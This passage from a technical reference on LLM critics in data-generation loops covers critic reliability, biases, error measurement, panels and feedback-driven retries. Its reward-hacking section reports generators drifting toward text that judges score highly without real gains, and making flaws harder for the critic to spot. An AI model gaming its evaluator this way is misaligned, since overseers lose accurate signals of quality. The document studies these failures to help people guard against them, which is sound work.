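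Reliability also depends on how widely the responses vary in quality, because that spread appears in the formula. Yagubyan deliberately chose strong responses, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.36 between reruns and 0.44 between questions. With the same variance between reruns, I calculate that a mixed set of responses with a standard deviation of 2 points would have a reliability of 4 / 4.36, or 0.92. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which another common coefficient was 0.5223 for a critic's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors, so the low value was due to the set of responses and not the critic.

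Finally, the studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues measured the stability of averages over many responses, and Yorke's results show that an average can stay stable while a fifth of the verdicts change.

In a regeneration loop, noise in the critic's scores matters most for responses near the threshold. In Yorke's reruns, outcomes changed on 43.4% of prompts where an earlier run had found an exact tie, but on only about 5% of those with a clear winner. Suppose the threshold is 7 and a response's scores would average 6.5 over many calls, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the noise is normally distributed, the response would pass about 20% of the time on one call and 7% of the time on the average of three. It therefore makes sense to rescore only borderline responses.

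Rescoring makes a critic's judgments more stable, but a stable judgment can still be wrong. In Yagubyan's comparisons, a single call matched the majority verdict of 50 calls 87% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 calls. On three of four sets of English essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the best critic's scores, averaged over three calls, differed from trained graders' scores by more than the graders' scores differed from each other.

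### The halo effect

In a halo effect, one impression of a response influences its scores on every dimension. A response might get a high accuracy score partly because it is warm and fluent. Separate thresholds for each dimension then offer less protection than they appear to, because the scores rise and fall together.

Scores on different dimensions should correlate somewhat, since good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and critic severity. The author registered the analysis before collecting any data. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 for 12 critics on Portuguese essays. For trained human graders marking different essays, in English, it was between 0 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another. By that comparison, critics showed at least as much halo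 as human graders.

The comparison mixed languages, essays and rubrics, so the author then had critics score the same English essays on the same traits as the human graders. The result reversed:

| | Critics, range | Critics, median | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No critic showed more halo than the more halo-prone human grader on either set. The author treats this second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved for two reasons. First, the comparison wasn't in the registered plan and followed a review prompted by the first result. Second, the measure is unstable. The human graders' values rose from a range of 0–0.26 to a range of 0.36–0.59 when the statistical model included the critics. A halo figure from one study therefore can't serve as a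 benchmark for another.

When six inexpensive critics scored each dimension in a separate call, median halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six critics.

Scoring each dimension in a separate call doesn't entirely stop other dimensions from influencing the score. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found this influence in critics that scored one dimension at a time. One critic, asked only about a summary's relevance, marked it down partly for being "somewhat disjointed", which is a matter of coherence. For their measure, CorrGap, they sort texts into two groups: those with similar human scores on all dimensions, and those whose human score on the dimension being tested differs from their scores on the others. If other dimensions influence the critic, its scores should match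 the human scores less well in the second group.

When general-purpose critics explained their judgment of a news summary's factual consistency and then scored it, their correlation with human scores differed by 0.12 to 0.22 between the groups. The difference was only 0.05 to 0.06 for a method that splits the summary into small claims and checks each one against the source. Narrow, checkable questions seem to reduce the effect of a general impression on the score. Li and Chaturvedi also had models delete irrelevant reasons from the critic's explanation and then score again, which brought the scores closer to human ones. In a regeneration loop, the same editing would keep complaints about style out of the feedback on accuracy.

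### Severity, self-preference, length and wording

A bias pushes scores in a consistent direction, so rerunning the critic doesn't reduce it. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that the largest bias was severity, the tendency to score responses high or low overall. The average scores of the 12 critics spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who compared the critics only by correlation would find them similar, although the same threshold would accept very different numbers of responses depending on the critic.

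With a pass mark of 600, one harsh critic wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Shifting its scores by their average difference from human scores on 100 essays changed those rates to 10% and 16%. A school would want this correction because it cuts the total error by more than half. A developer collecting training data might prefer the uncorrected critic, because a false reject only requires another attempt, while a false pass puts a bad response in the dataset.

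Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own writing highly may write well. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the experiment. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored all the models' selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most of the other models also rated Kimi's selections highly. After excluding two critics that gave nearly everything the same few scores, and adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the critics, they found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

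The bias returned when selections were labelled with an author. Critics gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Chae and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues, in which crediting blog posts to Claude raised their scores and crediting them to Gemini lowered them. The critic's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the response. This is harder when the critic and generator share a conversation, because the context reveals who wrote it.

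Chae and colleagues' selections contained no prose by the models, so the blind result doesn't prove that a model judges its own prose fairly. A model may prefer familiar phrasing, so using a different model as the critic is still a sensible precaution.

Length bias depends strongly on the critic. When Yang and colleagues padded responses with harmless generic text, they measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. GPT-4 was also less biased than GPT-3.5 in the repeated-list test. Because even the stronger models showed some bias, a loop should track the average length of accepted responses.

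A rubric's wording can influence the verdict regardless of the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a critic's verdicts from the rubric alone, and it did better than chance. This is partly to be expected, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. More worryingly, in a second experiment they used a model to write one response that met a criterion and another that violated it, and the critic's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the response and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

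The critic in that study, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and dates from 2024, and some of the generated pairs may not have been true opposites. Stronger critics are also sensitive to wording, though less so. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default prompt, about 7 percentage points more than reruns alone would produce, though the total score barely changed. Measurements of a critic may therefore no longer apply after even a minor edit to its prompt.

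### Measuring false passes and false rejects

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* recommends checking that a critic is consistent before comparing it with people. This order saves money because checking consistency needs no human labels. Dev and colleagues' open-source software automates several such checks. It rewrites a response to break the rubric, which should lower the score, and makes other changes that should not affect it, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or changing the length. It also submits exact duplicates. On two of the three benchmarks with formatting tests, the critics did worst on the formatting tests, so an extra blank line may affect a verdict more than a full paraphrase does.

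These checks can't show whether the critic accepts and rejects the same responses people would. To measure that, developers need a few hundred responses labelled by hand. They should draw the sample at random from the responses the critic will judge, including ones it would reject, and hide the critic's scores from the labellers. Rewritten responses need a separate sample because the critic's feedback has already shaped them.

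For each dimension, the labels and verdicts form a two-by-two table. Here is an invented example for accuracy, with 300 labelled responses:

| | Critic passes it | Critic rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label it good | 222 | 18 | 240 |
| People label it bad | 15 | 45 | 60 |

The false-pass rate is the share of bad responses that the critic accepts, which is 15/60, or 25%. The false-reject rate is the share of good responses that it rejects, which is 18/240, or 7.5%. Each rate uses one row of the table, so the false-pass rate depends on only 60 of the 300 labels.

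Overall agreement would hide the problem. This critic agrees with people on 89% of responses, but a critic that passed every response would agree on 80% and catch no bad ones. In a real case, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always predicting the same score for one set of chatbot responses matched the human labels 60% of the time, more often than any of their three main language-model critics did.

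With small samples, the uncertainty matters as much as the rate. The Wilson interval, which Yang and colleagues use for their accuracy figures, works well for small counts and for rates near zero. For $x$ errors among $n$ responses, with $p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Applied to the accuracy table and to two more invented dimensions from the same 300 responses, it gives:

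| Dimension | False passes | Rate and 95% interval | False rejects | Rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15 of 60 | 25% (16% to 37%) | 18 of 240 | 7.5% (5% to 12%) |
| Relevance | 3 of 15 | 20% (7% to 45%) | 14 of 285 | 5% (3% to 8%) |
| Clarity | 9 of 45 | 20% (11% to 34%) | 51 of 255 | 20% (16% to 25%) |

The critic's measured false-pass rate is the same for relevance and clarity, but the relevance figure is too imprecise to be much use because it comes from only 15 irrelevant responses. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many bad responses. For accuracy, that means 240 inaccurate responses, and if one response in five is inaccurate, people would have to label about 1,200 to find them. Writing flawed responses on purpose is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

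The table shows that the critic rejects a fifth of the clear responses, so the description of the passing score for clarity is probably too strict. After rewriting it, the developers should measure the critic again on fresh responses, because a prompt adjusted to fit one sample will perform better on that sample than on others.

The combined decision across all dimensions needs its own table. For responses that are good in every respect, the false-reject rates above would imply that the critic wrongly rejects 30% if its errors on the three dimensions are independent, 20% if the errors overlap completely, and 32% if they never overlap. Because of the halo effect, developers can't assume the errors are independent and should count the combined errors directly.

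Mistakes by the labellers distort all these numbers. Suppose the critic were perfect and people mislabelled 5% of the same 240 good and 60 bad responses. They would call 69 responses bad, including 12 good ones that the critic had passed, so its false-pass rate would appear to be 17%. A 5% error rate may be optimistic for subjective dimensions. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual human ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, though averages over several raters were acceptably reliable. At least two people should label each response, and a third can settle their disagreements.

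Measurements of a critic's errors apply only to the model version tested. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000. For four of the five updates, rescoring the same 20 essays under both versions was usually enough to detect a change, while the smallest change required about 100 essays. Developers should stay on one model version where the provider allows it and keep a small labelled set for rechecking the critic.

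### When several critics help

A panel of critics can outvote a member's mistake, provided the others don't make the same one. Take the 25% false-pass rate from the accuracy table. If three critics with that rate made independent errors, a majority vote would let through 16% of bad responses, and five would let through 10%. The gain shrinks quickly when their errors are correlated. These figures use the same statistical model as Yang and colleagues, the beta-binomial, which lets some responses fool most of the critics and others fool very few:

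| Correlation between errors | One critic | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 25% | 24% |

Repeated votes from one critic reduce noise but not the critic's biases, and in practice their errors tend to be highly correlated. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same critic repeatedly on the misleading response pairs, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

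Critics from different companies disagree more often than reruns of the same model. Yorke measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reruns of GPT-4.1 agreed with each other at 0.76, while GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.55. But Yang and colleagues' mixed panels did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest why. They studied two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, alongside language-model critics from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. When a decision model was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time for one decision model and 87% for the other. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been about half as high. So critics may disagree mostly about close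 calls and make the same errors on cases that look clear. Some of these shared errors could instead be mistakes in the human labels, which would also make unrelated critics appear to fail together.

Passing doubtful cases to another critic didn't help much either. When a decision model kept the verdicts it was confident about and sent the rest to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single critic, even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight. This did save money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much. But a decision model gives no reasons, so a loop that uses one still needs a language model to write feedback on the responses that fail.

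A panel can require all three critics to accept a response instead of deciding by majority. In the example, the false-pass rate then falls from 25% to 17% even at a correlation of 0.7, while the false-reject rate rises from 7.5% to 11%. That may be worthwhile when extra attempts take little compute. Adding critics that use different evidence should help more than adding critics from different developers. A program that runs the code in a response, or a model that can look up the facts, can catch an error that three language models all miss. The labelled sample can be used to test a new critic. If it rejects few of the 15 bad responses that the first critic passed, it adds computation but little accuracy.

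## Retrying with the critic's feedback

A critic's errors affect which responses enter the dataset. If the generator also receives the critic's reasons, those errors influence what it writes next too.

Redrawing without feedback is the simpler case. If draws for a given prompt are independent and each passes with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ draws passes with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Redrawing doesn't change the probability that a passing response is good. If 85% of the generator's passing responses to that prompt are good, a response that passes on the fourth draw is as likely to be good as one that passes on the first.

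Neither rule holds once the generator receives feedback, because the second response depends on the first and on the critic's message. The invented example below uses the accuracy critic from the previous section, which passes 25% of bad responses and rejects 7.5% of good ones. The generator's first responses are good 60% of the time. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are good.

| Second attempt | Good responses | Bad responses that pass | Pass rate | Precision |
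|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 60% | 25% | 66% | 85% |
| Feedback that gets real flaws fixed | 80% | 25% | 79% | 94% |
| Feedback that only makes flaws harder for the critic to spot | 60% | 50% | 76% | 74% |

Both kinds of feedback raise the pass rate by a similar amount, so the pass rate can't show which kind a critic is writing.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares picking among a model's outputs with changing its input text. Picking the best of $n$ draws shifts the distribution of outputs by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the generator's own distribution, or 0.64 for four draws. Limiting the length of a prompt gives no useful bound of this kind, because one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1%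 to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. That prompt was permanent, whereas a retry message affects one response, but both change what the model writes and not just which outputs are kept.

### What the feedback contains

A retry message can contain the failing score, the reason for it and a suggested repair. The feedback in the diesel example gave a reason and a repair.

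In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested what the critic's reasons and suggestions contribute. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and then a rewritten answer. GPT-5 rated 73.5% of the rewrites better than the originals. The share fell to 60.5% for a version trained without reasons, 61.6% for one without suggestions, and 62.4% for one that only rewrote. Reasons and suggestions therefore helped only when used together. GPT-5 also produced the training examples, so it may favour rewrites in its own style. Each rating covered only the criterion the rewrite was meant to improve, so it would miss damage to other qualities.

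Feedback also has to be about the specific response. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same first drafts of writing tasks with four kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback | Gain after one rewrite |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
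| A critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain came from having a second pass at all. The rest required a critique of the actual draft.

A critique that reads well may still be of little use. When Kim and colleagues replaced small critics with larger ones, a judge rated the critiques higher, but on average the generator didn't follow them more closely or improve much more. Similarly, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, found that human readers liked one of three baseline critics best, but its comments led to rewrites no better than the others'. That critic had learned from judgments of the critiques themselves, and it tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions. A developer choosing between two feedback prompts should therefore compare the resulting rewrites.

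### Editing or starting again

The retry message usually includes the failed response. This lets the generator keep the parts that were fine, but it also makes it more likely to repeat its mistakes.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured this with small models that write code. Each model tried 378 programming tasks and got up to eight retries on those it failed. Some retries used only the original prompt. Others added the failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

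| What the retry prompt adds | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did worse when they saw their failed program than when they started again. Adding the test output, which identified the failing input and the expected result, brought no measurable improvement over telling the model only that its program had failed. Verma attributes the worse results to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again. Across six model configurations, the disadvantage shrank as the quality of first attempts rose, and for the 7-billion-parameter model the difference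 was within the noise. Editing a failed program seems to do little harm when the first attempt is mostly sound.

For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia paid people to edit chatbot responses, but left out those that most annotators had rated unhelpful because they needed a complete rewrite. A loop could similarly send responses that are nearly good enough back with feedback, and generate new ones from scratch to replace those that score very low. Nobody seems to have tested what score should separate the two groups.

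Edits can also spoil what was already right. *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a 2026 study of systems that write research reports, found that revisions made after feedback failed criteria that the first version had met. To check the judge's verdicts, two of the study's researchers reviewed 30 such criteria and agreed with at least 95% of the verdicts on both versions. The critic should therefore score every dimension again after a rewrite, including those that passed before.

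The retry prompt may also include feedback from earlier rounds. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists all the issues found so far and warns the generator that fixing the latest one must not bring back an older one. This could prevent see-sawing scores like those in the acronym example from *Self-Refine*. The *ToolLoop* prompt also lets the generator reject feedback that contradicts the specification it is working from, if it gives specific proof. Without such a clause, a false reject can make the generator replace a correct statement with a wrong one.

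### Where feedback has helped

*ToolLoop* generates examples that teach models to operate software functions. In three stages, it selects the functions an example should use, writes a user request that needs them, and writes the calls with all their arguments. After each stage, a language model checks the output's meaning and fixed rules check its format. In the last stage, a parser also checks the syntax. If an output fails, it goes back to the generator with a specific message, such as "unmatched closing bracket in arguments field", for up to three retries.

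Most outputs passed on the first attempt. The second stage needed the most retries; 18.1% of the 11,024 retained examples failed there at least once. Of those, 56% passed on the first retry, 27% on the second and 18% on the third (calculated from the published counts). Another 280 examples never passed and were left out, mostly because errors of meaning persisted.

Zeng and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data and tested it on a public benchmark for function calls:

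| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.14% |
| Generated without checks | 79.97% |
| Failures discarded | 82.56% |
| Failures retried with feedback | 86.40% |

In this study, retries with feedback clearly beat filtering alone, which the proactive-chatbot study didn't test. But both versions started from the same number of first attempts, so the filtered set was smaller, and harder examples were especially likely to be missing. If failures in the three stages were independent, filtering would have kept about three-quarters of the examples. The retry version also used more computation. Neither study tested retries without feedback.

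In *ToolLoop*, a parser can identify the exact fault. For open-ended writing, a critic has to learn what useful feedback looks like, and the most direct training signal is whether the rewrite was better. Yu and colleagues had a critic write four critiques of each response. The generator then wrote $M = 5$ rewrites for each critique, and a judge compared every rewrite with the original. The critique's reward was

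$$\text{utility} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if rewrite $j$ beats the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. The judge made each comparison twice with the order reversed, since judges can favour whichever response comes first.

Training an 8-billion-parameter critic this way raised average utility on new prompts from 75.8% to 84.3%, as scored by GPT-4. An untrained critic of 70 billion parameters reached 82.2%. Training also helped on grade-school maths problems, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. The generators got 42% right at first, 58% after feedback from the untrained small critic and 71% after feedback from the trained one. In a blind test on 200 responses, people preferred rewrites guided by the trained critic 49% of the time and rewrites guided by the untrained critic 26.5% of the time. The trained critic did slightly worse only on question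 answering.

Kim and colleagues point out that this reward can credit the critic for an improvement it didn't cause, because a capable generator may improve a response while ignoring the critique. Their judge therefore reads the prompt, both versions and the critique together, and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced the 2.78-point gain in the table above, compared with 2.11 points from training on the outcome alone and 1.49 from an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic.

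They also trained the generator on the rewrites, using each successful rewrite as the preferred response and its first draft as the rejected one. In a human comparison on 50 prompts, most annotators preferred the trained generator on 42 and the original on 3. The critic worked best for the generator it had been trained with. Critics trained with other generators produced gains in the final model's score that were 63% to 76% as large. A developer who switches to a new generator may therefore need to train a new critic, or at least test the old one again.

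Nvidia's researchers trained both the critic, which writes feedback, and the editor, which applies it. They collected human feedback on about 82,000 responses and human edits of about 14,000, and used this data to train the two 70-billion-parameter models. At first the editor returned about 30% of responses unchanged, perhaps because human editors also leave most of a text alone. A second round of training, which rewarded good edits, stopped this.

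The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of mostly simple prompts, and on the much harder Arena-Hard. The original model is a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that Nvidia built on Llama.

| Who writes the feedback and who edits | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original responses) | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained critic, trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Trained critic, original model | 66.2 | 85.4 |
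| Original model does both | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| No feedback, trained editor | 67.4 | 84.5 |

The editor did best without feedback on simple prompts. On hard ones, only the fully trained pair improved by as much as two points, with a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. Llama 3.3, a weaker starting model, gained much more, rising from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena-Hard.

The original model's feedback was four to five times as long as the trained critic's and often included requests for more detail. Responses written with this feedback grew by 63% but did not improve on the hard prompts. The original model also left traces of the process in its edits, such as an opening line introducing the text as an edited response. These traces would enter the training data.

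### Feedback and redrawing at equal cost

Saunders and colleagues' comparison at roughly equal compute covered only summaries by 2022 models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues made the closest comparison for open-ended chatbot responses. They drew eight responses per prompt, collected about 16 useful comments on each, edited all eight and had a reward model choose the best. This took about 16 times as many tokens as a single response, roughly the same as best-of-16. The feedback system scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard and best-of-16 scored 88.5, with 95% intervals that just touch.

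This result favours feedback, but the critic and editor were trained on tens of thousands of human examples, and an automatic judge scored the responses. The human check compared the system with single responses from the original model, not with best-of-16. People rated the system's response better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance alone about 9% of the time.

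Models that criticise themselves do much worse. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods with a baseline on two sets of maths problems. The baseline solves each problem several times and takes the most common answer, using as many tokens as the method under test. For a 7-billion-parameter model, three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting scored 3.6 and 6.3 percentage points below the baseline on the two sets. The rewritten answers were exactly as accurate as a single attempt (88.7% and 66.7%) but used about five times as many tokens.

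These results don't transfer directly to chatbot data, because chat responses have no short final answer to put to a majority vote, and a separate critic may notice errors that a model misses in its own work. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found that adding an explicit critique step improved maths refinement in most settings, raising one small model's score from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 problems. That test compared rewriting with and without a critique, so it doesn't show that either is a better use of tokens than drawing new responses.

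I found no comparison using the same number of tokens with and without feedback for this loop, in which a separate critic reviews dialogue and people judge the accepted responses. Developers can run one by randomly splitting a few hundred failed responses into two halves, regenerating one half without feedback and the other with it, and having people label the results without knowing which method produced them. The half without feedback should get extra attempts to match the tokens used for feedback.

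A loop can also fail by never retrying. Mirzaei found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own answers correct on all 300 problems, so it never retried. In *ATLAS* (2026), a self-critic likewise accepted the first draft on most questions. Such a loop uses little compute and has a high pass rate, so developers should log how often it retries.

### Reward hacking inside the loop

In reward hacking, scores rise while the quality they are meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers had known it mainly from training, where a model's weights gradually adapt to a faulty reward. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that it can happen within a single refinement loop, without training.

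The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, detail and style. It also gave an overall score and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran for five rounds. The researchers used GPT-3.5 for both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

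They also varied how much of the history each role could see. The judge and the author each saw either the last round or the last three, which made four combinations. With 23 essays, each model produced 92 sequences of rewrites.

For comparison, the researchers hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities and first tested them on essays of known quality. Each essay was graded by three of them, using the judge's rubric. They saw the essays in random order, and no one graded two versions from the same sequence, so they couldn't reward an essay for having changed. The same language model also served as an "offline" judge, scoring each essay in isolation, without the history.

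With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the readers' scores stopped improving after one rewrite or fell in later rounds. Grammar has fairly definite rules, so the judge and the readers had less room to disagree.

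The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general weakness of GPT-3.5 as a grader, of the kind that appears in single scorings, can't explain the whole gap. The history must have contributed. The gap was clear when judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. The total length of the history can't be the reason, because the pairs with different numbers saw more of it than the pair that shared one round.

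Pan and colleagues suggest that when a model plays both author and judge in the same context, it comes to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly counts as improvements. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and with 23 essays, a real gap may not reach statistical significance. The study also never used different models for the two roles, so it can't show how much a separate critic would help.

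GPT-4 showed less reward hacking. Its judge still scored the essays higher than humans did, but the human scores rose again in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to reward hacking, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The critic should score each new version without seeing earlier versions or its earlier feedback. The short program at the start of this reference does this by passing the critic only the prompt and the current response. Implementations that keep everything in one long conversation lose this protection.

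### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and human ratings after every round. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question.

*Vibe Patenting* (2026) tested four rounds of revision on patent drafts for nine inventions. In one setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's reports and to 6.33 with only a general instruction to revise, so about 70% of the gain required no feedback. Scores levelled off with the general instruction but kept rising with the reports. Feedback that kept improving the drafts would produce this pattern, but so would drafts adapting to the judge. The paper warns against assuming that a professional would see improvements as large as the score gains.

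*LLM-REVal* (2025) ran research papers through repeated rounds of revision and review by language models, and the scores rose. Two annotators checked whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' complaints, and their findings were consistent with the higher scores, so at least part of the increase was probably deserved. Another part may come from how the papers were selected. All three model reviewers had scored the human-written papers in the loop below 6, and papers selected for low scores tend to score higher the second time even without revision.

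Some of those papers still scored low after the sixth round. Most were about the failures, risks or limitations of a technology, although human reviewers had given them average scores of 4.5 to 6.5 and a major conference had accepted several. If a critic is biased against a subject, honest rewriting can't raise the score. In a data-collection loop, prompts on that subject would use up their retries and drop out, or the generator would learn to soften the message until the response passed.

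Acting on a critic's feedback can make responses worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which checked results with programs instead of judges, found that when a judge lacked information it needed, acting on its feedback broke 66 constraints and fixed 28. The responses got worse with each of three rounds. The harm appeared with judges from two model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model. Feedback from well-informed judges helped in some cases, depending on the judge. Extra rounds are therefore still not safe by default with newer models, particularly when the critic can't verify what it is criticising.

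### Facts that leak through the feedback

If the critic has information the generator lacks, its feedback can reveal that information. In the proactive-chatbot study, for example, the critic could reveal the user's hidden background. Training on the resulting record then teaches a chatbot to act on information it won't have in real use. None of the studies above measured this effect, so this is an inference from how the loop works.

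In an invented example, the hidden background describes Amira, a nurse who works nights. She writes, "I've been sleeping badly." The generator suggests going to bed at the same time every evening. The critic scores this 2 for relevance because "Amira works night shifts at a hospital and sleeps during the day". The second response begins, "Since you work nights, try blackout curtains", and passes.

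The stored conversation contains Amira's message and the second response. Removing the feedback from this record doesn't help, because the leaked fact is in the response. A chatbot trained on many such records may learn to state guesses about strangers as facts. A better response would have asked Amira when she usually sleeps, but a critic that already has the answer may rate the question as having little value.

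The safest remedy is to show the critic only what the generator can see. This makes the critic's judgments worse when it needs the hidden information, as the damage done by uninformed judges shows. For example, the background may be the only basis for scoring relevance to the user's interests.

Developers can instead let the critic see the background but restrict what it passes on. In the revision experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the critic reads a rubric that the generator doesn't have and selects one to three improvement codes from a fixed list of eight. A separate model call, which never sees the rubric, turns those codes into written feedback. There are only 92 possible selections, so the critic can pass on at most about 6.5 bits of information per round. One round of this feedback still raised the average score from an independent grader in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.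 In Amira's case, a code such as "find out more about the user's situation" would lead the generator to ask her a question without revealing her job to it.

Even with restricted feedback, the critic's background knowledge can leak into the dataset. If the generator guesses night shifts, a new baby and stress at work in three successive attempts, a critic that knows the background will tend to accept the correct guess. The dataset then contains a lucky guess that looks like insight. This can happen with plain redrawing too, because the critic's knowledge affects which response is kept.

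A critic that sees only the conversation should therefore check whether the accepted response assumes anything about the user that the user hasn't said. *ToolLoop* similarly requires argument values in function calls to come from the user's request or the function's defaults. The same rule would have stopped "since you work nights". If a response fails, the generator should generate a new one from the original conversation, because including the failed response in the retry would expose the generator to the leaked fact again.

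## Setting the threshold and the retry cap

Developers can change the pass rule or the retry cap in a line of code. Together, these settings control how many prompts end with an accepted response and how much computation each prompt takes.

### Pass rules

A critic that scores several dimensions needs a rule for combining the scores. Averaging lets high scores offset low ones, which is reasonable for style and tone but not for accuracy. In the diesel example, the first response, which advised driving to a garage, scored only 2 for accuracy. If it had scored 10 for both relevance and clarity, its average would have been 7.3, enough to pass a threshold of 7.

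Requiring every dimension to reach its threshold prevents this, but fewer responses pass. Suppose 80% of responses pass on each of three dimensions. If the failures are independent, about 51% of responses pass all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the same responses fail on every dimension, 80% pass all three. If no response fails on more than one dimension, 40% do.

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates that show where real responses fall in this range. Its system, AnthroDial, generates casual text-message conversations in Chinese between invented characters. A critic applies checklists for ten dimensions, five for each message and five for the whole dialogue. The actual rates in the table come from the paper. The other two columns were calculated for this reference from the paper's pass rates for single dimensions.

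| What the critic scored | Pass rate if failures were independent | Actual pass rate | Pass rate if failures overlapped fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from a 9-billion-parameter model without extra training | 23% | 55% | 66% |
| Messages from the best trained model | 83% | 88% | 94% |
| Whole dialogues from the best trained model | 79% | 83% | 88% |

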